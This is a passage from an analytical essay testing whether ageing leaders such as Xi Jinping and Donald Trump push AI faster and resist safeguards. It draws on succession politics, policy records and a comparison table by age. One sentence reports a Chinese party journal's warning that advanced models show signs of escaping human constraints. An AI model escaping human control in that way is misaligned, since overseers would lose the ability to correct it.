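If people thought as the model assumes, older people should be more willing than younger ones to accept the risks of faster AI. Neither Bostrom nor Häggström gives poll results by age. A good poll would ask how large a risk of human extinction people would accept for a given number of extra years of life, and compare answers by age and between people with and without children. Asking whether AI is developing too fast would be a poor test, because people's answers also depend on whether they use AI, fear for their jobs or expect it to lengthen their lives.

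Bostrom cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The very old therefore seem to think they still have a lot to lose, though people who value life this highly might also want much more of it. The study of delayed losses discussed earlier also counts against the model, because older adults were more concerned about distant harm than younger ones.

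Other evidence suggests that people may care less about extinction than Häggström assumes. A LessWrong commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not regard human extinction as "uniquely bad" when asked in the simplest way. A ruler who felt the same might give little weight to what extinction would destroy beyond the lives of people alive today, which would make his *V* in the formula small.

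## Xi Jinping and Donald Trump: what two older leaders have decided about AI

Xi Jinping, 73, and Donald Trump, 80, lead the two countries whose companies build the most capable AI. Unlike the rulers in Bostrom's model, neither could launch superintelligence by himself, but each can restrain or encourage his country's companies. If age or a wish for a legacy drives their decisions, we would expect them to hurry, resist safety measures that cause delays, and favor target dates within their own term or likely lifetime. The dates are the most useful test, because fear of losing a race could make a leader of any age hurry.

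### Xi's missing heir

The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74, according to the Cuban news site 14ymedio (2026). A fourth five-year term as general secretary would keep him in power until he is 79. À Punt's *Xi Jinping prepara el seu quart mandat sense successor* (2026) describes a party meeting that closed on 29 October, where many seats were empty after Xi's anti-corruption campaign, as a prelude to that term. Xi joined the party's top committee in 2007, five years before he took over, so the elite knew whom to expect, but he has given nobody a similar position.

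IANS's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* (2026) reports that the investigation of Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary, surprised observers. Yang, a Chinese dissident, argues that Xi cannot tolerate an identifiable heir, but that leaving the succession open endangers his legacy and his family. The investigation is weak evidence for Yang's argument, because the announcement mentioned only suspected violations of party discipline and law, and Xi has removed many officials nobody saw as successors.

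Xi may still promote younger people as a group. The Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua reports an estimate by *The Economist* that the party's next generation could take more than 40 percent of Politburo seats. For Xi, many younger officials of equal rank would be safer than one chosen successor, since each would have reason to stop the others from getting ahead.

### Would a missing heir make Xi rash?

Much of the worry about Xi's age concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Xi could want the credit for unification, and he has fewer years left to earn it. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but had not necessarily decided to invade. The next party congress is due that year, but 2027 is also the army's centenary, a natural date for a military target. Xi's impatience over Taiwan also predates his old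 age. In 2013, when he was 60, he said that the two sides could not pass their political differences from generation to generation.

Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette, two analysts of Chinese politics, warned in 2021 that Xi's failure to arrange a succession could lead to a destabilizing crisis. The danger they describe would be greatest if he died or fell seriously ill, and it could arise without him becoming reckless. The lack of an heir could also worsen his decisions while he is healthy, because officials who might succeed him have good reason not to stand out and so may not tell him that a plan is failing. Brezhnev's colleagues had similar reasons to keep quiet in 1979.

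In a 2005 study of China's territorial disputes, the political scientist Taylor Fravel found that Chinese leaders usually compromised with neighbouring countries when they felt insecure at home, because they needed help or quiet borders. A contested succession might therefore make China easier to deal with. But Fravel's finding is about land borders, and no Chinese leader has offered a comparable compromise over Taiwan.

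Xi's purges could raise or lower the risk of war. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of its military commission. An army that has lost its commanders is less ready to fight, but their replacements may be less willing to contradict him.

### What Xi has said and done about AI

Xi's public position on AI has changed little as he has grown older. In 2018, at 65, he told the Politburo that China should lead in AI, study its risks and keep it safe and controllable. In April 2025, at 71, he told the same body that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and dangers, and he called for faster work on laws and an early-warning system for risks. In November 2024 he had also agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

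On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

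The essay is good evidence of what the party will publish, but not of what Xi privately believes. Chinese officials have also been inconsistent. In September the foreign ministry had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. The legislation has also been slow, since the government had already planned a draft AI law in 2023.

The evidence above does not suggest that age has made Xi impatient with safeguards, but he is still promoting AI. A government plan of August 2025 aims to spread it through most of the economy by 2030 and to build an "intelligent" society by 2035, when Xi would be 82. China set its best-known target, to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, in 2017. Xi was 64 at the time, and the constitution still required him to give up the presidency in 2023, seven years before the target date, so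 his own career does not explain the deadline well.

China's caution has explanations unrelated to Xi's age. The Communist Party wants control over any technology that could weaken it, and many of its AI rules are about political content. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would lose less from an agreement that slowed both countries.

### Trump's changing view of the danger

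Trump has been much less consistent. In February 2024, when he was 77 and out of office, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", The Washington Times (2024) reported. His example was a fake video in which he seemed to promote a product, so he was probably not thinking of human extinction. In 2019, he had issued an executive order supporting American leadership in AI.

Within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025, Trump repealed many of Biden's rules on AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI* reports that the plan proposed to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI abroad, and that Trump signed an order on exports at its launch. But the plan also called for the government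 to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI.

In April 2026 an interviewer asked Trump whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch". "There should be," he replied, according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). The next month he postponed signing an order on AI testing because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. On 2 June he signed a version that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the companies agree, Newsday reports. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

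A fear of dying soon can hardly explain the apparent impatience behind the shorter period. An American man of nearly 80 has about a 1 percent chance of dying in any 60 days. Even if early access delayed every release by its full length, the extra 60 days would have used up only about 6 percent of Trump's remaining term. Worry about Chinese competitors would be a better reason to care about two months.

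Trump's language hardened in September, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President", TechSpot reports. On 21 September he called warnings that AI would kill people a hoax and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In the same post he promised, "We will be careful", and said law enforcement would rein things in if necessary, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

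A week later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding" (Roll Call, *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon*, 2026).

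On 3 December Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. These deadlines count against the prediction because they speed up safety measures and, unlike the date Trump set for Golden Dome, are not tied to the end of his term. But the accord remains voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law.

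### Legacy and motive

Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. This is a journalist's judgement, but Trump's behaviour gives it some support. He has compared the accord to a constitution, predicted that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence". Renaming AI takes little effort and has no obvious strategic use, so a wish to leave a mark could reasonably explain it. That wish explains his refusal to regulate much less well, since his party and several of his advisers share that position.

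Trump's statements are a poor guide to his reasons. When an interviewer asked in June what he did differently in his second term, he said he didn't think about it and just wanted to get the job done, according to Axios's transcript (2026). Asked what the Iran war had taught him about the limits of his power, he said, "There are no limits", then conceded that he knew there were some. He may well be overconfident, but the remark was about military power, and he made similar boasts in his first term.

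Trump has also connected AI with medicine. After the accord, a reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, and Trump began by describing the "incredible" medical solutions that a good one could find. He did not mention his own health or a longer life. Xi talked with Putin about living to 150, but did not mention AI in the part the microphone caught. The public record contains no sign that either man supports AI because he hopes it will keep him alive. Such a motive would be unlikely to appear there, since Xi's speeches go through party drafters and neither leader's private papers are open.

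A desire for votes does not explain Trump's enthusiasm for AI well. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) describes him praising the "riches" of AI in November, just after the midterm elections went badly for his party and while local opposition was growing. The Constitution bars him from another term, so he can ignore voters, but a younger president barred from another term could do the same.

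### Advisers, companies and the race with China

Trump's advisers disagree about AI oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while AI adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that it would slow development or reduce competition. Trump's mix of dismissive speeches and modest safeguards could reflect this disagreement as easily as his own views. But Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force, told Curi that it works under the president's orders not to let anything block innovation. Trump therefore probably sets the overall direction, while others decide many of the details.

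The companies do not all want the same thing either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, says Trump calls him in the middle of the night (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Yet Trump is not simply doing what the leading developers ask, since Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all asked for more public oversight than he has accepted. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

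Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most often. After meeting Xi in September, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His adviser Michael Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But Biden faced the same rival and still required safety reports from American companies. Competition increases the disadvantages of safeguards, but leaders can disagree about whether safeguards are still worthwhile.

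### Would a younger leader choose differently?

Biden is the most useful comparison because he held Trump's office at almost the same age. His October 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, though it relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to AFP (2026). The table lists him and other politicians by age.

| Politician | Age at the time | Decision or position on AI |
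|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice-president | 40 | Told a summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future |
| Rishi Sunak, British prime minister | 43 | Hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up a state institute to test models |
| Emmanuel Macron, French president | 47 | Announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025 and called for simpler European rules |
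| Keir Starmer, British prime minister | 63 | Signed a technology deal with Trump in September 2025 |
| Donald Trump, US president | 78 | Repealed Biden's order in January 2025 |
| Joe Biden, US president | 80 | Required safety reports in October 2023 |
| Bernie Sanders, US senator | 85 | Proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026 |

The two oldest politicians in the table wanted more safeguards than Trump, and the youngest wanted fewer than Sunak, who was about his age. Starmer's deal, described in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), also promoted joint work between the two countries' research and standards institutions, so it does not clearly favor either more safeguards or fewer. The politicians in the table are a selection and held very different offices, so the table cannot rule out a small effect of age, but it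 does show that age is unlikely to decide AI policy.

Xi can't be compared with a predecessor or a likely successor on AI, because Hu Jintao gave up the party leadership in 2012, before today's kind of AI existed, and nobody knows who will follow Xi. Vance is next in line to Trump and about half his age. His speech suggests that he would not be more cautious about AI, though a vice-president can hardly criticize the president's policy in public.
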